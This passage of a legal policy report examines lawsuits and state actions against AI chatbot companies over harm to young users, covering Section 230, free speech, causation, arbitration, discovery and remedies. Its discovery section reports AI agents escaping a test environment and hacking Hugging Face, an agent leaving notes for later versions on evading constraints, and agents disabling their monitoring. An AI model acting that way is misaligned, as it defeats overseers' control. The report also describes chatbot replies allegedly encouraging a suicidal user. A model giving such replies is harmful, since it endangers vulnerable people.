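Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. A teenager writes her own Instagram posts, but OpenAI's model writes the answers she gets from ChatGPT. Under the statute, anyone responsible for creating content "in whole or in part" counts as its provider, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that it played no part. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text written by AI falls outside the law's protection, but his comment was not a ruling.

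A company could argue that Section 230 protects it because its model learned from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt. That argument is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it comforts a lonely teenager. Character.AI might have pointed out that users write the names and descriptions of many of its characters, though Garcia alleged that even those characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway's order does not discuss Section 230, so it gives later courts no guidance on these arguments.

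The social media rulings are still useful here because a court that lets families sue over design when other users wrote the content has even less reason to stop them when the company's own model wrote it. The most authoritative ruling came on 10 April 2026, when the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court became the first state high court to consider whether Section 230 bars claims that a company knowingly addicted young users, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). The justices unanimously let the state's attorney general sue Meta, reasoning that she was blaming the company for its own conduct in allegedly designing Instagram to exploit children's vulnerabilities and misleading the public about its safety.

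Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, harshly criticised the ruling. He wrote that courts had already decided more than a thousand Section 230 cases, so judges who start again from the statute's plain language are usually working towards a result they want. A more practical objection is that an endless feed would not keep a teenager awake if nothing in it were interesting, so a claim about the feed is partly a claim about other people's posts. This objection is much weaker in a case against a chatbot, because the conversation contains no posts by other people.

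Trial judges in California have mostly agreed with the Massachusetts court. In November 2025, Judge Kuhl refused to end the Los Angeles cases on Section 230 grounds (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). She rejected the defence again in June 2026, when she denied Meta and YouTube a new trial after the K.G.M. verdict (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Another judge, in San Jose, tentatively ruled against TikTok in the state's suit (Bloomberg Law, *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers was more receptive to the companies in her 2023 ruling.

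Meta and TikTok asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn the parts of the trial judge's rulings that had gone against them. The court could have decided how Section 230 applies to addictive design, but on 10 August 2026 a three-judge panel dismissed the appeals for lack of jurisdiction in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026). A company that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court normally cannot appeal until the trial judge has finished with the case. There is an exception for a few important rulings that a later appeal could not put right, but the panel held that it did not apply.

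In *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), EPIC welcomed the decision but acknowledged that the court had avoided the merits. Delaying appeals still helps plaintiffs, because a company with a good Section 230 argument may now have to hand over its documents and sit through a trial before an appeals court will consider that argument. The states' trial against Meta opened eight days after the ruling.

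### Free speech and the right to listen

The First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures, because damages can punish speech just as a fine can. Character.AI argued that the amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. In a passage quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company wrote that courts had consistently dismissed suits blaming media and technology companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

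California has precedents on both sides. In 1975 the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a contest in which two teenage listeners raced to find a disc jockey and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The court rejected the station's free-speech defence. But in 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. A conversation with a chatbot resembles a record in that it consists of words, but a chatbot writes new words in reply to each message, including those from a troubled user.

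It is harder to say whose free speech is at stake. A chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, as Conway noted, so Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer. Later defendants can use this part of her ruling.

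Character.AI still had to show that its chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech. Judge Conway replied that the company had to explain how the two were alike, since games convey ideas through plot, dialogue and music that people created. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Barrett distinguished between an algorithm that carries out a person's decision to exclude a message and an AI system that makes the judgement itself. Conway thought Character.AI was closer to the second and was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech "at this stage".

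Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. If the company hadn't settled, it could have returned to the question with more evidence. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the company had no right to an immediate appeal. In July 2025, Conway refused to certify the question for an early appeal.

FIRE, a free-speech group, called her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised it. A good argument for their position is that a reader can learn from a chatbot's explanation of a disease or a law even if no human chose the words. If governments could freely suppress such answers, readers would lose something free speech is meant to protect. A higher court may well find this convincing.

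Treating chatbot output as protected speech would not necessarily defeat the families. Free-speech law does not protect fraud, and a requirement to check ages or alert parents need not dictate what a chatbot writes. But speech protection could limit the changes a court can order. Garcia had asked for an injunction that would have fundamentally altered the chatbots, and Character.AI argued that this would violate other users' right to interact with them. A judge could order an age check more easily than a ban on particular subjects.

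OpenAI is making a First Amendment argument in a federal case in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the reply from the widow of a man who died in the attack. A decision there would not bind the San Francisco court, but it could be the first to apply the argument to ChatGPT.

### When a suicide or a crime comes in between

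Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. Hospitals and jails were exceptions because they had custody of the person. Character.AI made a related argument that it had no legal duty to prevent Sewell's suicide. His mother, Garcia, conceded that the company had no physical custody of him but argued that its control over the app was enough to create a duty. Judge Conway found no legal authority for that argument.

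The judge found a duty in a different Florida rule, which requires anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, to take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the app was dangerous when they released it. At trial she would still have had to prove causation, by showing that the app contributed substantially to her son Sewell's death. Sewell's therapist, unaware that he used Character.AI, had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Garcia alleged that the app had caused these problems, but the defence could have argued that they had other causes.

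The company also challenged causation on the failure-to-warn claim, arguing that Garcia had to show that she monitored Sewell's technology or routinely read warnings. Conway ruled that it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. In Florida, however, this claim fails if the plaintiff ignored a warning or already knew about the risk. As the dangers of chatbots become better known, companies will be able to argue that plaintiffs knew the risk, as cigarette companies did once every pack carried a warning.

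Four of the eight cases in the original California petition also plead negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). This doctrine lets a plaintiff use the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, and these plaintiffs rely on California's law against aiding suicide. Because that law exists to prevent suicides, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that a suicide was too remote a result. But a court might decide that the law covers only people who intend to help someone die, and the families would still have to link ChatGPT's replies to the deaths. Conway allowed a negligence per se claim based on a Florida law against online sexual conduct with minors, but mainly because neither side had argued the point properly.

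Jurors may care more about the timing of a conversation than about these doctrines. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how ChatGPT allegedly sent 23-year-old Zane Shamblin an approving farewell on the morning he died. A company would struggle to persuade a jury that such a message was irrelevant, even if Shamblin's troubles had begun long before.

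In *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (Kuhl, 2026), the judge refused to end K.G.M.'s negligence and failure-to-warn claims against Meta before trial. Her case is only a limited guide, because she was suing over her own illness and no suicide or crime came between the product and the injury.

Causation is even harder to prove when a user hurts someone else. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A teenager who harms himself was using the product, so the company has more reason to foresee the danger to him than to a stranger.

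### Arbitration and terms of use

Many online services require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A family in arbitration has no jury, and the public may never see the evidence. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce these clauses, but only if there is a valid contract.

Children have an unusual advantage here, because in most states a minor can cancel, or "disaffirm", a contract. Garcia did this on her son's behalf in her complaint. Conway mentioned the disaffirmance only when she let Garcia seek the value of Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. She did not rule on arbitration.

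A company can argue that a teenager should not be able to use an app for months and then reject its terms, and that an arbitrator, rather than a judge, should decide whether the contract is valid. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a Senate hearing that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms when he signed up. The outcome can also depend on whose claim it is. In many states a wrongful-death claim belongs to the parents, who may never have accepted any terms.

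Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft send ChatGPT users' claims to arbitration. But that dispute was about cloud computing, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to children's claims.

Some arguments based on a contract's terms also survive its cancellation. OpenAI could no longer enforce its ban on discussing self-harm as a contract term against Adam Raine's family, but it could still tell the jury that he had misused the product and that the company should therefore pay less.

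### Why attorneys general face fewer obstacles

Most of these defences weaken when a state accuses a company of deception. The state is challenging what the company told parents, so it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT is a product. Section 230 is a weak defence because the company wrote its own advertisements, and the Massachusetts court allowed deception claims against Meta for much the same reason. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that an employee's arbitration agreement did not bind a federal agency that sued the employer, and a state can make the same argument because it never agreed to a chatbot's terms.

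| Defence | A family's claim over an injury | A state's claim over deception |
|---|---|---|
| Not a product | Could end strict-liability claims, but not ordinary negligence | Irrelevant |
| Section 230 | Weak when the model wrote the text, but largely untested | Weaker, because the company made the statements |
| Free speech | Undecided for chatbot output | Does not protect misleading advertising |
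| Causation | Often the central dispute | Usually unnecessary for penalties, but may matter for compensation |
| Arbitration | Depends on the minor's contract and whose claim it is | Does not bind the state |

When Garcia sued Character.AI under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, she had to allege that the deception had harmed Sewell. She could do this for characters that insisted they were real people, because she alleged that he had believed them. Her claim over characters that posed as licensed therapists was weaker, because she never specifically alleged that he thought they were licensed. However, Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI under the same law, can win an injunction without identifying a child who believed a false statement. To collect penalties, the state must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

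OpenAI can still defend against these claims by arguing that its statements were true, or that a word like "safe" is too vague to mislead anyone. Florida's case is therefore stronger where it relies on the specific promises in OpenAI's advertisements to parents.

States also lose part of their advantage when their claims go beyond deception. Bernard and Hendrix observe that many of the claims the eight states brought against OpenAI in October resemble those Meta settled in August. Some of the claims against OpenAI concern product design, and OpenAI can again raise Section 230 and free speech in response. A state that wants a court to change how ChatGPT talks to teenagers may have to overcome the same objections as a family suing the company.

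### What appeals courts have decided

Plaintiffs have won several appeals, but the rulings are narrow. In the western states, *Lemmon v. Snap* established in 2021 that Section 230 doesn't protect a company from every claim about its own design. Massachusetts's high court ruled against Meta, and the state's lower courts must now follow that ruling, but it addressed only the Section 230 defence and not whether the allegations were true. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling covers only when a company may appeal. None of the three cases involved a chatbot.

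The newer legal points rest on trial judges' orders, which other courts are free to reject. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* is the main authority for treating a chatbot app as a product and for doubting that its output is speech. Because the case settled, no higher court will review that order. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like Garcia's would encourage more suits but might give plaintiffs "false hope" about the outcome.

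Google's planned appeal against the K.G.M. verdict may produce the next important precedent, because a published decision from a California appeals court would bind Schulman in San Francisco. If the court ruled that Section 230 protected YouTube, OpenAI would still have to explain why the law covers text that its own model generated. A ruling against K.G.M. on causation could help OpenAI more, because the families suing it also have to separate a product's effects from the other influences in a young person's life.

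## Discovery: forcing internal documents out of AI companies

The Raines' accusation that OpenAI deliberately relaxed ChatGPT's safeguards around suicide rests largely on rules that OpenAI published. Discovery could reveal what those rules leave out, such as who proposed the changes, whether anyone objected, and what the company's data showed afterwards. But plaintiffs can demand only documents relevant to their own case, so a suit over a child's injury gives them little right to see how a developer contains models it hasn't released.

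### How a request becomes a document

Maya's parents would start by sending Northlight a written list of the documents they want. In California, Northlight would normally have 30 days to respond, and it would probably object to much of the list. The two sides' lawyers would then negotiate which employees' files to search, which dates to cover and which search terms to use. If they couldn't agree, the parents could ask the judge to order Northlight to comply.

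The judge would look first at relevance. California's rule is broad, requiring only that a document relate to the subject of the case and either be admissible or seem likely to lead to admissible evidence. Federal courts tie relevance more closely to the parties' claims and defences. They also require proportionality, weighing the burden of a request against its likely benefit in light of the amount at stake, each side's resources and who already has the information. California judges similarly limit requests whose burden clearly outweighs their value.

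Northlight could withhold confidential legal advice, but not the facts the advice was about. Sending a lawyer a copy of the testers' report would not make the report privileged. Northlight would also have to list the documents it withheld as privileged, so the parents could challenge its reasons.

Trade secrets get weaker protection. In 1992, a California appeals court ruled that plaintiffs suing over a failed tyre could get Bridgestone's secret rubber formulas only by showing that they needed them to prove their case, which they had not done. An AI company could likewise argue that parents don't need its training code or its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A test report would be harder to protect because it bears much more directly on what the parents have to prove and would help a competitor less.

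Judges often deal with these objections by issuing a protective order that lets only the lawyers and their experts see sensitive documents. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that a court may forbid a party from publishing what it learned through discovery. Once a lawyer relies on a document in an important court filing, journalists can ask the judge to unseal it, and the company needs a stronger justification for keeping it secret.

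Lawyers can also question employees under oath in depositions, usually for up to seven hours each. California courts generally shield top executives from depositions unless they personally know something that the plaintiffs can't learn from anyone else. The Raines allege that Altman personally rushed the launch of GPT-4o, which would be a good reason to question him.

### One request, two tests

Suppose Maya's parents ask for every document about how Pip's safeguards perform in long conversations. The request is clearly relevant, because they claim that Pip failed in long conversations and that Northlight knew it might.

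Proportionality is harder. Suppose Northlight's first search finds 400,000 documents. If a reviewer reads 50 an hour and costs $100 an hour, the review would take 8,000 hours and cost $800,000. A judge might limit the search to the year before Maya's illness and to the dozen people who tested Pip or decided when to launch it. If that left 10,000 documents, the review would take 200 hours and cost $20,000, which is modest for a case about lasting heart damage.

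The parents then ask for records of every time an unreleased Northlight model got out of its test environment. There may be only thirty pages, so producing them would cost very little, but Maya never used those models and their escape did not make her ill. The parents could argue that the records show the company is careless. Judges are usually wary of that argument, because carelessness in one part of a business doesn't prove carelessness in another.

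The table applies the same reasoning to other records. It is only a rough guide, since judges have wide discretion over discovery.

| Record | Connection to the child's injury | Would a judge order it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch schedules and messages about them | May show that the company cut safety testing short | Probably |
| Safety-test results for the model the child used | Show what the company knew | Probably |
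| Behaviour guidelines, with drafts and revisions | Show who changed a safeguard, and why | Probably |
| The child's own flagged chats | Show whether the company's systems noticed the danger | Almost certainly |
| Other users' flagged chats | May show that the company knew of similar cases | Perhaps as totals or an anonymous sample |
| Tests of whether the same model could help build a weapon | Slight | Probably not, unless the same documents cover both |
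| Containment of unreleased models | None in most cases | Probably not |
| Security of model weights | None, and disclosure could itself be dangerous | Very unlikely |

A youth-protection suit is most likely to uncover catastrophic-risk practices through documents about launch schedules. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, later described the safety testing of GPT-4o as "squeezed". If so, a memo about the testing schedule might cover weapons tests as well as self-harm tests. OpenAI could ask to redact the parts unrelated to the suit. The records would also concern a model launched in 2024, so they would show how the company made scheduling decisions then, but not how it contains its newest agents.

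### An attorney general can ask before suing

Courts give states wide latitude to demand documents before suing. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that a federal agency may investigate merely because it suspects a violation, or because it wants assurance that there isn't one. California courts apply a similarly loose test to state investigators. The investigators must have authority to conduct the inquiry, their demand must be reasonably specific, and the documents must be relevant.

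If Northlight advertised that it "rigorously tests every model", an attorney general could ask for the thirty pages that Maya's parents couldn't get, because a model's escape is relevant to whether the advertisement was true.

The subpoena that New York's attorney general served on OpenAI for the 42 states seeks more than a family's lawyer could easily get. It seeks documents including product road maps, notes by testing and safety teams, and messages about changes to models, according to Hoodline's *New York Legal Blitz Puts San Francisco's OpenAI on the Hot Seat* (2026), which summarised other outlets' reports.

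If a company sends too little in response to a subpoena, the attorney general has to negotiate or ask a court to enforce it, and the company can argue in court that the subpoena is too broad. The public may also learn nothing unless the attorney general sues or publishes the findings.

### What has come out so far

The Raines' amended complaint, filed in October 2025, shows how much plaintiffs can learn without discovery. It traces three versions of OpenAI's rules on self-harm. In July 2022 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with its first Model Spec, a longer set of instructions for how its models should behave. Under this version, ChatGPT was supposed to give people in distress room to talk, direct them to help, and "not change or quit the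 conversation". In February 2025, two months before Adam Raine died, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section that called for extra care.

The Model Spec is public, as Futurism pointed out, so none of this required a leak or a court order. It is also less one-sided than the family's summary suggests. Ostrovsky (2025) noted in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that the rules still forbade ChatGPT to encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal leaves a suicidal person feeling dismissed, and that staying in the conversation gives the chatbot a chance to direct them to help. The family's lawyers say OpenAI made the change to keep users engaged. Internal messages from the spring of 2024 could show which explanation is closer to the truth.

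The amendment makes those messages more important. Ostrovsky reported that it changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The Raines now have to prove what OpenAI knew, and they have little direct evidence. They allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what they suspect but can't yet prove.

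They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, yet never ended a conversation. His last photograph, of a noose, allegedly scored zero. The family could have produced such scores itself by running Adam's chats through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to software developers. It would still need discovery to show what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time and whether any employee saw it.

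Some of the most useful evidence came from OpenAI voluntarily. On the day the Raines first sued, the company wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 included new results for GPT-4o, which the Raines also cite. GPT-4o had scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when the test was a single question, but it scored 73.5 percent in longer conversations. (The longer tests may also have used harder questions, so length might not explain the whole difference.)

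Some of the most revealing sworn testimony about OpenAI so far has come from a case unrelated to children, Elon Musk's suit over the company's shift away from its non-profit origins. In October 2025, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he had written for the board, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Musk's lawyers could ask about the board because his claims concerned how OpenAI was run.

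### The dispute over loss-of-control records

States began asking for records about OpenAI's unreleased models after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, told Altman to preserve the evidence. Their letter (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026) lists eleven categories of material, including the unreleased model involved, any earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents, staff warnings about safeguards in testing, and notes that an agent had reportedly left for later versions of itself on how to get around OpenAI's constraints.

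A preservation letter warns the company that the states may sue, but it doesn't entitle them to see any records. Because the company has been warned, a judge can penalise it if records later disappear, for example by letting jurors assume that the missing records were damaging. The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. They told it to stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the attack until it could run such tests safely, but they could not enforce that demand with a letter.

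Alabama went further three weeks later. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena that rests on the state's consumer-protection laws, according to MLex (2026). Gizmodo (2026) reported that it demanded documents about the hack and the testing behind it, details of every employee involved in training the model, and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand. The deadline was 14 September. Employees may be slower to object in writing if they expect a state to ask who they are. OpenAI told CNN, in a story carried by KION, that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings.

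California opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November it sued, accusing OpenAI of endangering and misleading the public. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. It alleges that its subpoenas yielded only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms, and that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

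OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, described the company's conduct differently in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

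The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have published a lot about the Hugging Face attack while saying little about other incidents, and Pusateri's statement doesn't address the redactions. But some of what California calls stonewalling could be ordinary delay, since Bonta sued less than seven weeks after the late-September subpoena and large companies often take months to produce documents.

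According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The number doesn't show how serious those incidents were, which is presumably why the state wants the details. The lawsuit gives the state another way to request them. California's claims are about how OpenAI tests and contains its agents, so records on those subjects, which would be irrelevant in the Raines' case, are central to this one.

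### Private chats and grieving families

Discovery can expose people who never chose to be involved in a lawsuit. On 3 December 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which wanted to keep the logs secret.

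Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown the specific, compelling reasons needed to outweigh the public's interest in access to the conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had pointed to a police investigation and to British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She set the release for 8 December. At the plaintiffs' request, she held back conversations about weapons and explosives. She refused their request to redact possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor are a central issue in the case.

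Her ruling on the Stored Communications Act could affect many more users. That federal law limits what services may disclose of their users' messages, and companies often cite it to resist civil subpoenas. Corley held that OpenAI had failed to show that the law applies to ChatGPT. A company with better arguments might still persuade another judge, but for now users' chats may not have the same protection as their email.

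The chats in the Tumbler Ridge case at least belonged to the person whose actions were in dispute. In a New York copyright case, judges ordered OpenAI to give news publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, although almost none of the users had anything to do with the dispute. Families trying to show that ChatGPT endangered other teenagers could ask for a similar sample. Removing names offers users limited protection because they confide so much about their lives.

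Plaintiffs have to hand over documents too. OpenAI asked the Raines for "all documents relating to memorial services or events" for their son Adam, including eulogies, videos and attendance lists, according to a document quoted by Futurism. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". OpenAI has a legitimate reason to look for witnesses who knew about other troubles in Adam's life, because the case may depend on what caused his death. It could probably find them through less painful requests, and a judge can limit unnecessarily intrusive demands. Even so, some parents may decide not to sue if they expect to be asked for a recording of their child's funeral.

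### Discovery as regulation, and the case for not knowing

Some legal scholars think these costs are justified because discovery does part of a regulator's job. In *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), Diego Zambrano compares it to a federal agency's power to subpoena records, and argues that forced disclosure deters harm and changes how whole industries behave. He is mainly concerned with laws that Congress expects private plaintiffs to enforce, so his argument applies less well to state tort claims. Wendy Wagner, like Sharkey, values tort suits for the information they bring out. In *When All Else Fails* (2007), she argues that these suits can sometimes uncover what manufacturers know about their products' dangers when agencies can't.

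The comparison is weaker when a case settles. A regulator can keep asking questions after a company pays, but a family's lawyer has to do what is best for the family, which may mean accepting money and leaving the documents sealed.

Wagner had also described the main danger ten years earlier, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Plaintiffs have to prove that a product caused their injury, so a manufacturer that never studies its product's long-term effects is harder to sue. An AI company might be safer in court if it never measured how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers. California's failure-to-warn rule reduces that advantage because it also covers dangers that were knowable but not known. However, a plaintiff then has to prove what research would have found.

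There is some evidence that companies respond to the risk of disclosure by limiting what they research or record. In September 2025 current and former Meta employees told Congress that, after Frances Haugen's leak, the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since 2022. A month later, a judge in Washington, D.C., refused to let Meta withhold certain legal advice as privileged, finding that its lawyers had told researchers to block or change results about harm to teenagers. Meta called the advice routine. In 2024 a federal judge in one of Google's antitrust cases, which did not concern safety, criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail.

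The best evidence on the other side comes from hospitals. Joanna Schwartz's *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013) surveyed hospital staff responsible for risk and patient safety, and interviewed 35 of them. It found that hospitals had become more open about errors, although many people had assumed that fear of malpractice suits would stop staff from reporting them. It also found that many hospitals used information from lawsuits to find problems their own reporting systems had missed. But hospitals have outside accreditors, and many states keep hospitals' internal reviews of mistakes out of court, so they have more reason than AI companies to investigate mistakes and less to fear from doing so.

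OpenAI has also kept publishing safety findings. It released its report on GPT-5 after Garcia had sued Character.AI, and the Raines promptly used the results in their complaint. More than a year later, with dozens of suits pending, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had disabled their monitoring, and it published research suggesting that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta cited both in California's complaint, according to Boone. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep testing, since customers won't rely on an agent that ignores instructions. Lawsuits are more likely to change how employees record what they find. Employees may write fewer candid memos and copy in lawyers more often. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this change, and it would leave later plaintiffs with less to obtain in discovery.

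## Court orders and settlement terms that change how a product is built

OpenAI and Character.AI have both changed how their chatbots treat minors since families began suing them. By early December 2026, no judge was known to have ordered either company to redesign a chatbot for young users, and the families who settled with Character.AI have not disclosed their terms. As far as public reports show, the companies chose to make these changes and could reverse them.

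### Three routes to a redesign

If Maya's parents won at trial, they could ask the judge for an injunction ordering Northlight to change Pip, as New Mexico did when it won limits on teenagers' hours on Instagram. An injunction deals with future conduct, so the parents would have to show that the danger was likely to continue. Northlight could reply that it had already replaced the model Maya used. The judge could still order changes, since a company can go back to its old practices once a case is over. But a company that fixes a problem early has a better chance of avoiding an order.

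In a consent judgment, the two sides write the terms and the judge approves them. The US Supreme Court held in 1986 that these terms may go beyond what a court could have awarded after a trial, as long as they stay within the general scope of the claims.

Northlight could also change Pip while the case was pending. This is the quickest route, but Northlight would decide what to change, and nobody could ask a judge to punish it for changing Pip back.

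### How far a judge can go

An injunction has to fit the violation the plaintiff proved. In 1941 the Supreme Court considered an order against an employer that had refused to bargain with a union. The order also forbade the employer to interfere with its workers' rights in any other way, and the Court struck that part out. A judge may forbid acts similar to those the defendant committed, but one violation doesn't justify policing everything else the defendant does. If a jury found that Pip's safeguards failed in long conversations, the judge could order Northlight to repair them and test the repair, but the verdict wouldn't justify an order about how Northlight contains its unreleased models.

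The order must also be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to adopt a "reasonable" data-security programme. The order did not specify what LabMD had to do or stop doing, and the appeals judges feared that a trial judge would end up managing the company's security through repeated hearings.

An order to respond appropriately to distressed teenagers would cause similar trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who graded its models' replies in such conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A judge will hesitate to punish a company for a reply when clinicians disagree about whether it was bad. Engineers also replace models within months, whereas an injunction can last for years. Judges therefore have good reason to prefer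 requirements that anyone can check, such as a default setting or a locked account.

In a San Francisco case that did not involve a minor, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. He had recently left a mental health facility, and she feared he would use ChatGPT to plan violence. At an emergency hearing on 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He also gave the company four days to hand over the man's chat logs. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring it. Kahn had made no finding on the merits, and the order did not require OpenAI to change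 the product.

### Checking that the company complies

After a court order or settlement, someone has to check whether the company obeys it. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies, from FTC privacy orders to police reform agreements, and draws lessons for social media and chatbot cases. Half of its eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, which is suing OpenAI, so they have an interest in strong remedies, but the paper is frank about which remedies have disappointed.

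The simplest check is a report written by the company. FTC settlements often require one after a year, but these reports can become formulaic. An audit by outside experts is harder to fake, and Chapman and colleagues suggest timing audits to a company's product releases. They also want an independent monitor who can inspect records, interview employees and report to the court. Police departments have worked under monitors for years, with uneven results. Some antitrust settlements use a committee of technical experts, and a similar committee here would partly make up for a judge's lack of engineering knowledge.

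The paper advises against relying on staff training, which is standard in FTC orders but has not been shown to improve product design. It also warns that compliance officers and committees can become a formality when an order threatens revenue. A less familiar term comes from the opioid settlements, in which several drug makers agreed to stop rewarding staff for selling more opioids. A chatbot company could similarly agree to stop paying bonuses for features that keep teenagers online at night.

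If a company breaks an order, the plaintiff can ask the judge to hold it in contempt and fine it until it complies. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that a judge should not hold a company in contempt when there is fair doubt about whether the order covered its conduct, which is another reason to write precise terms. Government agencies can also seek penalties. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 FTC privacy order. The settlement order also created a board committee, partly so that Mark Zuckerberg could no longer make privacy decisions alone.

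Even precise terms leave many decisions for later. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* notes that important choices about how to carry out and evaluate Meta's new protections have yet to be made.

### What OpenAI changed, and when

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) promised parental controls "soon". The company said it had planned to publish its safety plans after its next major update, but published them earlier because of "recent heartbreaking cases".

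A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised the controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detected that the teenager was in acute distress. OpenAI said it had begun building tools for families earlier that year.

In October OpenAI announced that it had updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It also added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

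OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, eleven weeks after Florida sued and on the day that Meta's trial against the states opened. OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone its system estimates to be under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The version restricts conversations about suicide, self-harm, romance and sex, and it is not supposed to suggest that it has personal feelings (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*).

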